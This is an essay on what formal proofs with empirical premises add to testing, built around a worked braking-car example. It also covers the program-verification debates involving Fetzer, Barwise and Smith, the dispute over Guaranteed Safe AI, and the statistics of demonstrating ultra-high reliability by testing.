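# What a proof with empirical premises adds to testing

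## A proof with empirical premises, and the claim that it reduces to testing

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and engineers have extended it to software, embedded controllers and camera-guided vehicles. When the system is a physical machine, the proof is about a mathematical description of the machine. It applies to the machine itself only if certain statements about the real world are true, for instance that the brakes are as strong as described. Mathematics cannot establish such statements, so someone has to measure. Some critics conclude that such a proof gives no more than one could learn by running the machine many times and counting the failures, but defenders of formal verification disagree.

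### Models, specifications and premises

A *model* is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, precise enough to prove theorems about. A model of a braking car might consist of an equation of motion, a rule for when the brakes come on and a range of possible sensor errors. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "the distance to the obstacle never reaches zero". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure, in which an engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and the specification to verify, and a verification program outputs "yes" or "no". A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the specification. Some programs also provide a proof with a "yes".

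Getting the specification right is a separate task. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, re-examined Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the firm Mobileye that includes a provably safe following distance. The original formula compared where two cars come to rest after an emergency stop. A car with much better brakes than the one ahead could satisfy the formula and still hit the leading car partway through the stop. Koopman and colleagues also required the rear car to stay behind at every moment, and derived a further formula for those cases.

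An *empirical premise* is a statement about the real world that a proof needs and that only observation can support. A *conditional proof* rests on such premises and shows that the specification holds if they hold. Even verified hardware depends on empirical premises. According to *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021), a chip with verified logic will work in place only if it was made and installed correctly and receives correct data and power. *Computational Logic* (2017) compares models to schoolbook physics problems with frictionless surfaces, and warns that proofs about a model that is too unrealistic will miss some of the ways the real system fails. Checking the model against reality is therefore a separate job, and testing is one of the tools for it.

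What someone has proved of the model is the *model guarantee*. The matching claim about the deployed system is the *real-world guarantee*. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of published work on computer-controlled physical systems, give the rule that leads from one to the other. Let m be the model and x the materials that went into it at design time, such as training data and calibration logs. Let w be the real system and e the conditions it meets in operation. The model guarantee Ĝ is a property of m and x, the real-world guarantee G is a property of w and e, and the assumptions A may involve all four. Then:

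(m, x satisfy Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy G)

If the model guarantee holds and the assumptions are true of the real system in its real surroundings, the real-world guarantee follows. If an assumption is false, the machine may still behave well, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it to. Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out either true or false. One of their examples is "no distribution shift", the assumption that what the system observes in operation follows the same statistical distribution as the data its designers used to train and calibrate it.

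*Testing alone* means running the system on a finite number of cases and inferring its reliability from the results, with no proof. It yields *statistical assurance*, a bound on the probability of failure with a stated confidence, such as "95 per cent confidence that fewer than one approach in a thousand ends in a collision". A tester can reach such a bound without knowing anything about brakes or cameras, provided the test cases are a fair sample of what the system will meet.

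### A car that brakes for an obstacle

A car drives straight at a stationary obstacle. A camera takes pictures at short intervals, and a neural network, a program that its designers trained on example images, estimates the distance from each picture. Once an estimate is 39 m or less, the controller applies the brakes fully and holds them until the car stops. The system is a *closed loop*, meaning that its actions change what it senses next. Braking, for example, changes the distance and therefore the next picture. The specification is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. The proof uses five premises.

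| Premise | Kind | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is at most 20 m/s (72 km/h) | Condition of use | The driver goes faster |
| The first distance estimate is above 39 m | Condition of use | The obstacle comes into view late, round a bend |
| At most 0.5 s passes before full braking, sampling included | Physical | A slow computer, or brakes slow to build up pressure |
| Full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s² | Physical | Rain, worn tyres, a downhill slope |
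| The estimate is within 3 m of the true distance | Learned perception | Odd lighting, or an object unlike those in the training images |

All five premises are bounds rather than exact values. Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without specifying the exact temperature. Similarly, a car that brakes at 8.4 m/s² one day and 9.1 m/s² the next satisfies the fourth premise on both days.

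The proof is short. If no estimate ever falls to 39 m, the car never gets near the obstacle. Otherwise there is a last estimate above 39 m before the brakes come on, because the first estimate was above 39 m. Take the instant of that last estimate as the moment of triggering. Since the estimate is wrong by at most 3 m, the true distance at that moment is at least

39 − 3 = 36 m.

The half second runs from the same moment, so it includes the wait for the next picture as well as the computation and the build-up of brake pressure. In that time the car covers at most

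20 × 0.5 = 10 m.

Then it brakes. A car that slows at a constant rate a from speed v comes to rest in a distance v²/2a, and faster slowing only shortens this, so braking takes at most

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m.

The car therefore needs at most 35 m and has at least 36 m. It stops with a metre to spare.

Published proofs of road safety use the same arithmetic. The RSS following distance is the distance a car covers during its response time plus its braking distance, minus the braking distance of the car in front. If the car in front is stationary and the following car does not accelerate during its response time, this gives the 10 + 25 m above. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, explains that such a proof reduces future safety to a condition the car can check now, and that this is impossible without assumptions about how other vehicles will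 behave. In the braking example, the corresponding assumption is that the obstacle stands still, which is easy to overlook because it is in the description of the scene and not in the table. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) warns that larger models can contain assumptions so deeply embedded that even the modellers are unaware of them.

Suppose that the road is wet and the car slows by only 5 m/s². Braking from 20 m/s takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m, and with the 10 m it travels during the delay, the car needs 50 m. If the obstacle was 36 m away when braking was triggered, the car hits it at nearly 12 m/s, or about 43 km/h. The theorem and its proof are still correct, because they cover only cars that slow by at least 8 m/s², and this one did not.

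Ordinary rain could cause a failure like this. Lumetta and Roy Choudhury (2022), in the lecture slides *ECE 101*, put deceleration on wet asphalt at two thirds of its dry value, which would reduce 8 m/s² to 5.3. The car might not reach 8 m/s² even on a dry road. The table in the Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives an average family car a braking distance of 27 m at 70 km/h, which implies a deceleration of about 7 m/s². At that rate the car in the example would need nearly 39 m and could crash. The figure of 8 m/s² is therefore a claim about a particular car, its tyres and the roads it uses, and one can check it only by braking hard on those roads and measuring. Tests of anti-lock brakes in *Vehicle Deceleration Levels during Wet-to-Dry Transitions on an Asphalt Surface* found a readily identifiable boundary between wet-road and dry-road deceleration, so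 one can at least test the premise with instruments. They also found lower deceleration than earlier tests had found on another asphalt of similar texture depth.

A designer could choose a more cautious premise, but a useful car has to rely on premises that can fail. In Lumetta and Roy Choudhury's table, deceleration on ice is one ninth of that on a dry road, so a car proved safe on ice in the same way would have to start braking almost 240 m away. Koopman and colleagues found the same difficulty with following distances. For two cars at 25 m/s, their computed safe gap ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m depending on how well each can brake, and they doubt that other road users would tolerate a gap fit for an icy hill on a warm summer day.

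The three kinds of premise call for different kinds of checking. Conditions of use define where the guarantee applies, and the car can monitor both conditions in the table because it has access to its own speed and first estimate. Seshia and colleagues recommend looking for assumptions of this sort, which a system can check efficiently while it runs. The car can measure its deceleration only when it brakes, which is late to discover a problem, although Koopman and colleagues suggest testing the brakes occasionally during the drive.

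The camera premise is harder, because the car has no true distance to compare its estimate with. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think strong assurance is feasible for automatic emergency braking within narrow conditions of use, but they have in mind a simple sensor such as radar. They describe a view, standard among engineers of critical systems, that nobody can assure the accuracy of a picture of the road built by a trained network. The network is too opaque to analyse, and tests cover only a fraction of the scenes it may meet. Researchers who still want a proof state a *perception contract*, a bound on the perception error that suffices to prove the rest of the system safe. The 3 m bound in the example is such a contract.

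### The reduction claim and the replies to it

The *reduction claim* is that a proof with empirical premises gives nothing beyond statistical assurance. The arguments for it come largely from a dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to check an AI system's outputs against a formal model of the world and a safety specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that figures about real machines are "just estimates and not guarantees". He gives the example of self-driving cars. Lives are at stake, and developers have spent millions on the cars and use formal verification on the onboard models, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. He makes the same point about the Mars rover Perseverance. Its engineers verified that the landing software was free of internal bugs, but this did not prove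 that the rover would land safely, or even that the lander's computer had no faulty transistor.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, also makes this objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the proof has not solved the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

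This argument can be taken further than either of them takes it. Even if the proof is flawless and the list of premises is complete, any confidence the proof gives us in the real-world guarantee must come from the premises. Engineers support those premises by braking a finite number of times and showing the camera a finite number of scenes, then inferring from these samples that the bounds will hold in future. This is statistical assurance, and deduction cannot make the evidence stronger.

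Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) carry out such a calculation in full in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. From sample runs they build a model that gives ranges for its probabilities instead of single values, and they prove that within this model the chance of an unsafe run is at most β. They then collect data in a new environment and compute a probability of 1 − γ that the new environment falls within the model's ranges. They conclude, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Peper and colleagues present this as an advance because the guarantee weakens gradually as the surroundings change. But the result also supports the reduction claim, because it is a bound on the probability of failure, with a stated confidence, that rests on a sample. On this view the proof is unnecessary, since a tester could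 have reached a statement of the same form by driving the whole car in the new environment and counting collisions, without having to defend a model.

Defenders of such proofs have three replies. First, a proof makes its assumptions explicit. Ammann argues that other approaches to safety also depend on assumptions about the world but can leave them unstated. Second, a proof shows where evidence is necessary. Koopman and colleagues, who anticipate the charge of "just shuffling uncertainty around", prove safety within fixed bounds on road and vehicle, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the car is inside those bounds. Third, a single proof covers every combination of speed, delay, braking and camera error that the model permits. There are infinitely many such combinations, and a tester can try only finitely many.

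## Philosophical arguments: what can be proved about a physical system

Decades before the dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI, philosophers and computer scientists were arguing over what a proof can establish about a machine. They were debating *program verification*, which means proving that a computer program does what its specification requires. In 1969 Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, called programming an exact science because, in principle, one can deduce everything a program will do from its text. Rapaport (2012), in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a bibliography of the dispute, also quotes a more guarded statement by Hoare. Once the program, the hardware and the compiler (the software that translates the program for the machine) have been proved correct, one can predict the results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

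### Objections to program verification

The earliest well-known attack on program verification concerned trust in proofs rather than electronics. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through one another. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. If it survives, other people restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process catches errors, though sometimes late. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. The paper argued that proofs about programs never go through this process because they are long and tedious and nobody wants to hear about them, so people have to believe them blindly or not at all.

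This objection concerns whether the proof is correct, and a reliable proof checker would largely answer it. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a 1989 draft reply to the critics, the computer scientist John McCarthy recalled that researchers had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and had planned to have computers check them. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 review of the dispute, the logician Jon Barwise added that programmers can make the task easier by writing with verification in mind. In his limited experience, the proofs seldom needed much ingenuity.

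The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had misunderstood proof but were right that verification must fail. In the braking car example, they would have asked who had checked the arithmetic, while Fetzer would have accepted the arithmetic but denied that it guarantees anything about a car. In *Program Verification* (1988), he distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as the method of long division, and one can prove theorems about it. A program is a causal model of such a procedure, which makes a physical machine go through the steps.

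1. To verify a program is to guarantee how it will behave when a computer runs it.
2. A computer running a program is a complex causal system.
3. We can know how a causal system behaves only from experience.
4. Knowledge from experience never has the certainty of a mathematical demonstration.
5. Therefore no proof can guarantee how a running program will behave.

In a summary that Barwise quotes, Fetzer said that abstract things can have "conclusive absolute verifications" but physical things can have only "inconclusive relative verifications". Barwise takes "relative" to mean that the conclusion depends on contingent facts. On that reading, an inconclusive relative verification is a conditional proof with empirical premises, like the one about the braking car.

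Readers disagreed at the time about how much Fetzer meant to condemn. Three critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, summarised his practical conclusion as a warning that there is little to gain and much to lose from fruitless efforts to guarantee reliability. According to Barwise, Fetzer called their summary perfectly reasonable, provided they meant that the verifiers, not he, aimed to guarantee performance. But when ten computer scientists accused him of calling verification useless, he denied it, writing that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. In a later newsgroup post, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

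Fetzer argued that a proof about a machine cannot be certain. He did not make the reduction claim, which goes further and says that such a proof is worth no more than a series of tests, and nothing in his five steps supports it.

### Replies to Fetzer

Ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) attacked the first step of Fetzer's argument in *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal that had published him. They said he had set up a straw man, because the technical literature carefully described the limits of proof and he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had in effect promised one, though not in those words.

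In his 2025 essay *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Lawrence Paulson says that Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. McCarthy came close to that position when he wrote in his draft that the goal of verification was to eliminate "testing the program on cases". But in the same draft he listed what can still go wrong after a proof: the machine may fail, the manual may misdescribe it, the compiler or the proof checker may have faults, and the specification may not capture what the customer wanted. He hoped proof would replace only the testing that compares a program with its specification.

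Bevier, Smith and Young, whose letter Barwise reports, accepted that verification is about physical computers and gave up the claim to certainty. They regarded verification as a physical science that aims to predict very accurately how running programs behave. A physical AND gate does not always behave like the logical function it implements, but they considered the difference small enough to make Fetzer's objection inconsequential. They argued that anyone who denies all connection between the gate and the function must also deny that mathematical models of reality can be useful, and so must give up physics.

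John Dobson and Brian Randell, also reported by Barwise, accused the verifiers of overselling and Fetzer of confusing the reasons why something is so with the reasons for believing it. They argued that a proof is evidence that a program will run correctly rather than a cause of its running correctly, and that a proof shows that certain kinds of error are impossible. They added that observation can refute the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly but can never prove it.

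Barwise thought that these defenders had given up too quickly on the claim that program verification is mathematics. If applied mathematics is possible at all, he argued, program verification can be a branch of it. He described two ways of applying mathematics. In one, people state axioms that seem true of the world and deduce consequences from them. In the other, they build a model out of mathematical objects and prove theorems about the model. The theorems hold of the world on the condition that the axioms are true, in the first case, or that the model fits closely enough, in the second. That condition usually can't be proved mathematically. Barwise concluded that applied mathematics cannot generally give certainty but can give justified true belief.

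Barwise traced much of the quarrel to what he called the *Fallacy of Identification*, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Mathematicians treat the two as the same while they search for a proof, because their intuitions about the thing guide them to theorems about the model, but they have to separate them again when the proof is finished. Barwise thought that Fetzer drew this distinction clearly for computers and that his opponents did not. He also found the same mistake in Fetzer's definition of a real proof as a sequence of formulae that obeys fixed rules. That definition is a logician's model of proof, and mathematicians had been proving theorems for thousands of years before the model existed.

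A misquotation in Barwise's article illustrates the fallacy. He copied Hoare's remark about exact science from Fetzer without checking it, and the quotation was missing the words "in any given environment". When the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed this out, Barwise replied that "environment" is ambiguous, since it can mean either the physical surroundings in which a computer runs a program or an abstract mathematical object that represents them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer's argument refutes his claim. If he meant the mathematical object, the proofs are possible, but their usefulness depends on how accurately the object represents the surroundings.

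Barwise also pointed out that if the axioms are nearly true and the world is "continuous enough", the conclusions will be nearly true as well, so approximate premises are often good enough. The braking car meets this condition. If it decelerates at 7.8 m/s² when the proof assumes at least 8, it needs 25.6 m to brake instead of 25, and it still stops before the obstacle because the proof left a metre to spare. Software often fails the condition. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. In such a system, a slightly false premise can make the conclusion entirely false. The discontinuity also limits testing, because a tester cannot infer from 25 leaves what will happen with 26.

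Other replies attack Fetzer's conclusion more directly. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, offers a refutation a few lines long. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a logical truth, every program satisfies it. So verification is possible in at least one case. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but such a specification requires nothing of the machine, so the proof is of no use to an engineer. The refutation does show that what can be proved depends on what the specification requires, which Ladkin thinks Fetzer failed to consider.

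Critics have also charged Fetzer with refuting himself. In one version of the charge, people check arguments with brains, paper and computers, which are all causal systems. If nothing that depends on a causal system can be conclusive, nobody can conclusively establish Fetzer's argument either. He could answer that an argument may be valid whether or not anyone can be certain of it. But a verifier can say the same about a proof that a program is correct. Mathematics and verification are then more alike than Fetzer wanted, because in both the validity of a proof is separate from a person's grounds for trusting it.

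### The world around the computer

Barwise was optimistic about models of computers, which he described as "in above average shape". People design computers and understand how they work, so they often have good reason to trust the models. He was much less optimistic about other models. He distinguished the correctness of a program, which carries out a given algorithm, from the correctness of a computer system, which carries out a task in the world. Proving a system correct requires a reliable model of its environment, including its users. A model of a user might have to cover her beliefs about the program, her likely wishes and how well she handles a mouse. Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He noted that many faults in released programs occur because the designers failed to foresee a situation or a use, not because of programming errors. He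 expected the trouble to be worst in critical systems such as air traffic control.

He was drawing on the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, whose paper *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth, which the designers had not allowed for.

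Smith places the model between the computer and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions correspond to a model, and program verification relies on it, but there is no such theory of how the model corresponds to the world. A proof of correctness therefore shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". His example is a program to factor a number C into A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless.

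McCarthy's draft makes a distinction that explains why a proof for the Thule station might not have helped. Philosophers of language separate what a speaker does in saying something, such as giving an order, from the effect of saying it, such as getting someone to obey. McCarthy applied this distinction to programs. An *illocutionary* specification relates a program's inputs to its outputs and internal data. A *perlocutionary* specification concerns what happens in the world as a result. For a program that directs landings at an airport, the illocutionary specification might include the rule that it clears an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. A mathematician can check whether the program follows this rule using its text and the properties of the programming language. The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely, which depends on accurate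 sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and there being no aircraft outside the system. McCarthy argued that one can prove the perlocutionary specification too, within a mathematical theory of all these things.

An illocutionary proof for the early-warning system would have shown that the computer raised the alarm whenever the radar returned certain patterns, without mentioning the moon. A perlocutionary proof, that the computer raises the alarm only when missiles are coming, would have needed the premise that only missiles produce those patterns. If the designers had written that premise down, somebody might have asked what else could produce them. This is the best argument for the view that proofs make assumptions explicit, but it is a modest one, since the designers could have written the premise down and still not thought of the moon. Smith himself accepts that attempts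 at proof often bring errors to light, because people have to set out their model fully.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, accepts that requirements are the weak point but rejects Smith's general conclusion. Smith held that every abstraction "does violence" to its subject because it leaves things out. Ladkin replies that leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. The statement that his jacket is red is true or false whether or not he also mentions its size and buttons. He contrasts this with a scale model of an aircraft, whose length and weight differ from the real aircraft's. Like the statement about the jacket, a premise such as "full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s²" is literally true or false of the car, even though it leaves out the car's colour and the temperature of its brake discs.

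Ladkin also argues against the idea that we can reach the world only through models. If that were so, nobody could compare a model with the world or tell a good model from a bad one. But people do make such comparisons, as Smith does when he explains that the early-warning model failed to match the facts in a crucial respect. The lack of a general theory of how models relate to the world does not prevent engineers from checking whether a particular premise is true.

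### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and others proposed in 2024, relies on a model of the world, so the hardest part of Barwise's problem is central to it. When an AI system gives advice or takes actions among people, its effects depend on what those people do. A useful specification is therefore likely to be perlocutionary, meaning that it covers those effects, and the world model has to include human behaviour.

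Andrew Dickson objects, much as Fetzer does, that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Barwise's answer applies here too: the same is true of all applied mathematics, which engineers have good reason to rely on. Nora Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact, which is similar to Ladkin's remark about the jacket.

Dickson's objection to the word "guarantee" is stronger. Dudley made the same complaint about "proof" in his letter to Barwise. He wrote that an applied mathematician might predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to *prove* that the satellite will be in a certain small region at a future time. Someone who promises a guarantee about the world but delivers a conditional proof has promised too much, unless they state the conditions with the promise.

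Verification moves the problem around, as Zac Hatfield-Dodds complained, but moving a problem can be useful. Ladkin shows how with a logical device. Suppose engineers have proved that a system does P whenever its hardware works. They can then write the specification as "P, or the hardware has failed". If the system fails to do P, they know to call a hardware engineer instead of sending the programmers back to their code. In the same way, if the braking car hits a stationary obstacle and the proof is sound, at least one of the five premises was false. Investigators can check speed, first sighting, delay, deceleration and camera error in turn, whereas a tester who has only counted collisions has no such list.

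Ladkin treats people the same way. A flight crew's manual can be as precise as any other specification, and one can prove that the aircraft and its surroundings behave properly *if* the crew follow it. He admits that making sure they follow it is harder, but regards this as separate from the rigour of the proof. For AI safety, making sure that people behave as the proof assumes may be most of the problem. A proof that an AI system is harmless provided its users behave as described is of little use if no one can describe how users behave.

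Hatfield-Dodds can therefore argue that verification replaces the problem with a harder one. A tester can try a system on people without a theory of how people behave, but a verifier needs one. This objection is about the effort and feasibility of verification, and it is stronger for systems that depend on human reactions than for those that depend on stopping distances, which are easy to model.

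Smith thought that a proof is at best "added insurance" and that people should trust a program only after it has worked for a substantial time in its real setting. But he also considered a proposed missile-defence system of about ten million lines of code, which nobody could ever test in a real war. Designers could simulate a war instead, but Smith pointed out that a simulation tests the program against a model of the world and does not examine how that model relates to the world. When designers cannot try a system in its real setting without risking a catastrophe, proofs and simulated tests both depend on such a model, so an objection to relying on models gives no reason to prefer the simulated tests.

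### Whether the reduction claim follows

A proof adds no observations to those that support its premises. From this the critic infers the reduction claim, that running the whole system a finite number of times could give us everything the proof does.

That does not follow, because it matters what the engineers have observed. Suppose they brake a car hard two hundred times on an empty track, time its computer and brakes in a workshop, and compare the camera's estimates with distances measured by laser. No car has driven at an obstacle in this work, so a tester who wants to bound the rate of collisions has no trials to count. With the short calculation of stopping distance, the same records are evidence about whether the car will hit an obstacle when travelling at 20 m/s, even though the calculation adds no observations.

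Tests of the whole car cannot replace evidence about the premises. A car that always slows by 7.8 m/s² would pass every braking test that satisfied the other four premises, even though the fourth premise is false for that car. The tests show that the car stops but not how quickly it decelerates, so they are a poor basis for predicting what it will do with a heavier load. However, only a test of the whole car can reveal an assumption that the proof leaves unstated. The proof assumes that the obstacle stands still, but real obstacles sometimes move. Someone who drives the car on real roads may discover this by accident, while someone who measures the brakes will not. A proof can fail because a premise is false or missing. Testing also needs premises, including that the sample resembles later use, and it can fail if that premise is false.

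Some premises also have a kind of support that the critic overlooks by treating all the evidence for them as samples. Paulson notes that we expect the sun to rise tomorrow partly because it always has, but also because we have an elaborate theory of the cosmos that predicts eclipses with great accuracy. The theory still rests on observation, and Paulson does not claim that it escapes the problem of induction, the question of why the past should be a guide to the future. But it draws on observations of many things besides sunrises. Similarly, engineers trust the formula for braking distance because of what they know about motion, and they would trust it for a new car that had never braked. A tester who counts collisions without considering how the car works makes no use of that knowledge.

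Barwise drew a related distinction between two ways of supporting a model. Sometimes people understand a thing well enough to explain why the model fits it, as they may with a computer they have built. More often they have only the model's record of successful predictions. The reduction claim is most plausible where the support is entirely of the second kind, as it is for the bound on the camera's error in the braking example. The engineers have little evidence for that premise beyond a sample of pictures, so the guarantee for the car can be no better supported than that sample allows.

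A defender can also object that the reduction claim proves too much, because every engineering calculation has empirical premises. Calculating whether a bridge will carry a load, for example, relies on the measured strength of steel and an estimate of the traffic. If a proof with such premises gives nothing beyond statistical assurance, then the bridge calculation gives nothing that one could not learn by building many bridges and counting how many collapse. Ardis and colleagues raised a similar objection to Fetzer, warning that his argument would apply to any research that analyses programs without running them, including most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied in print that his position did undermine results in those areas, but only so far as people misunderstood their significance.

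Fetzer could agree because he was denying only certainty, which no sensible engineer claims for a bridge. The reduction claim is harder to maintain, because it implies that structural calculations add nothing to a record of collapses. Yet those calculations allow engineers to build a bridge unlike any before it and to be confident in it before it carries traffic.

The critic's better answer is that bridges are different. De Millo and colleagues remarked that we trust the classical equations of stress because we see bridges that stand. Those equations have a long record, and small errors in the premises usually make small differences to the result. A trained network has a short record, and a small change in its input may change its output a great deal. These problems are worse for world models that include human behaviour. All of this may be true, and it is a serious reason to distrust particular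 proofs. But it gives up the critic's general claim, because weak support for certain premises leaves open that others have strong support. Barwise similarly held that we have no more reason to doubt a theorem about computers than any other theorem about a model of the world, provided that the evidence for the model is equally good.

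## Statistical theory: what testing alone can support

According to the reduction claim, a tester who runs the whole system often enough learns as much as they would from a proof with empirical premises. Statisticians can calculate how many runs that takes. The number is manageable for modest goals, but far too large to carry out for the failure rates that people demand of aircraft.

### The bound from a clean record

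Suppose a tester drives the braking car at a stationary obstacle n times, and it stops in time on every approach. Let p be the unknown probability that it hits the obstacle on any one approach. If the approaches are independent, meaning that the outcome of one makes no difference to the chances on the next, the probability of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The tester decides how much luck to allow for, conventionally 5 per cent, and rules out every value of p that would make a clean record less likely than that. The largest remaining value satisfies

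(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the car makes 3,000 approaches without hitting the obstacle, the tester can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Claiming at most 1 in a million takes about 3 million approaches without a hit. At a minute per approach, 3,000 approaches take 50 hours, and 3 million take nearly six years of driving day and night. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more approaches, because the bound after n approaches without a hit changes from about 3/n to 4.6/n. If the car hits the obstacle once in n approaches, the 95 per cent bound is about 4.7/n.

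The 95 per cent figure describes the method, not this particular car. If the true failure probability were above 3/n, a tester would see no failures less than one time in twenty.

The bound does not depend on how many different approaches are possible. Speed, light and road surface can combine in infinitely many ways, but a fair sample still bounds the overall failure probability, just as a poll of a few thousand voters works in a country of any size. However, the sample cannot show that no combination fails. If a fault causes a collision once in a million approaches, a tester who makes 3,000 approaches has only a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing a collision.

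### One failure in a billion hours

The requirement engineers quote most often for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this reasonable for a critical flight system. They calculated that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need 3 billion hours (more than 340,000 years) without a failure to support the requirement.

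Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA for a somewhat stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a single failure would take 114,155 years to appear with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

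Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a system is to go on working after a clean test. Theirs is a Bayesian calculation, in which an assessor starts with some opinion about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the evidence. If the assessor starts with no opinion and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is one half when t equals t₀. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the assessor should give even odds on another 1,000 and a probability of about 91 per cent to the next 100. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours would first require a billion hours of operation without failure.

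An assessor with a strong initial opinion can conclude more, but mostly because of that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The assessor essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that such a belief needs a scientific foundation. They considered formal proof as a possible source, but cautioned that proofs can contain errors and that they apply to a description of the product and its environment, not to the product itself.

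These results weaken the reduction claim for systems that must be extremely reliable. A tester could not have obtained the same assurance by running the whole system, because the tests would take too long. A justified belief that a system fails only once in a billion hours must therefore rest on another kind of evidence. A proof may not be able to supply that evidence, since its own premises may be no better supported.

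### The record of a driverless fleet

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

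That minimum applies to a fleet that never kills anyone. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a fleet needs about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. If they are 5 per cent safer, it needs 215 billion. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a fleet could show a 20 per cent improvement in reported injuries in 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

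At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company finds that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. It also finds 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which means about 3 instead of 58. These are Waymo's own results, but they rest on federally required crash reports and on methods the company has published in peer-reviewed journals.

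By the same reasoning as for the braking car, 3 crashes in 271.3 million miles support a rate of at most about 2.9 per 100 million miles. The human benchmark for those streets is about 21, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. The bound of 2.9 also applies to fatal crashes, which belong to the same category, but this bound is higher than the national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

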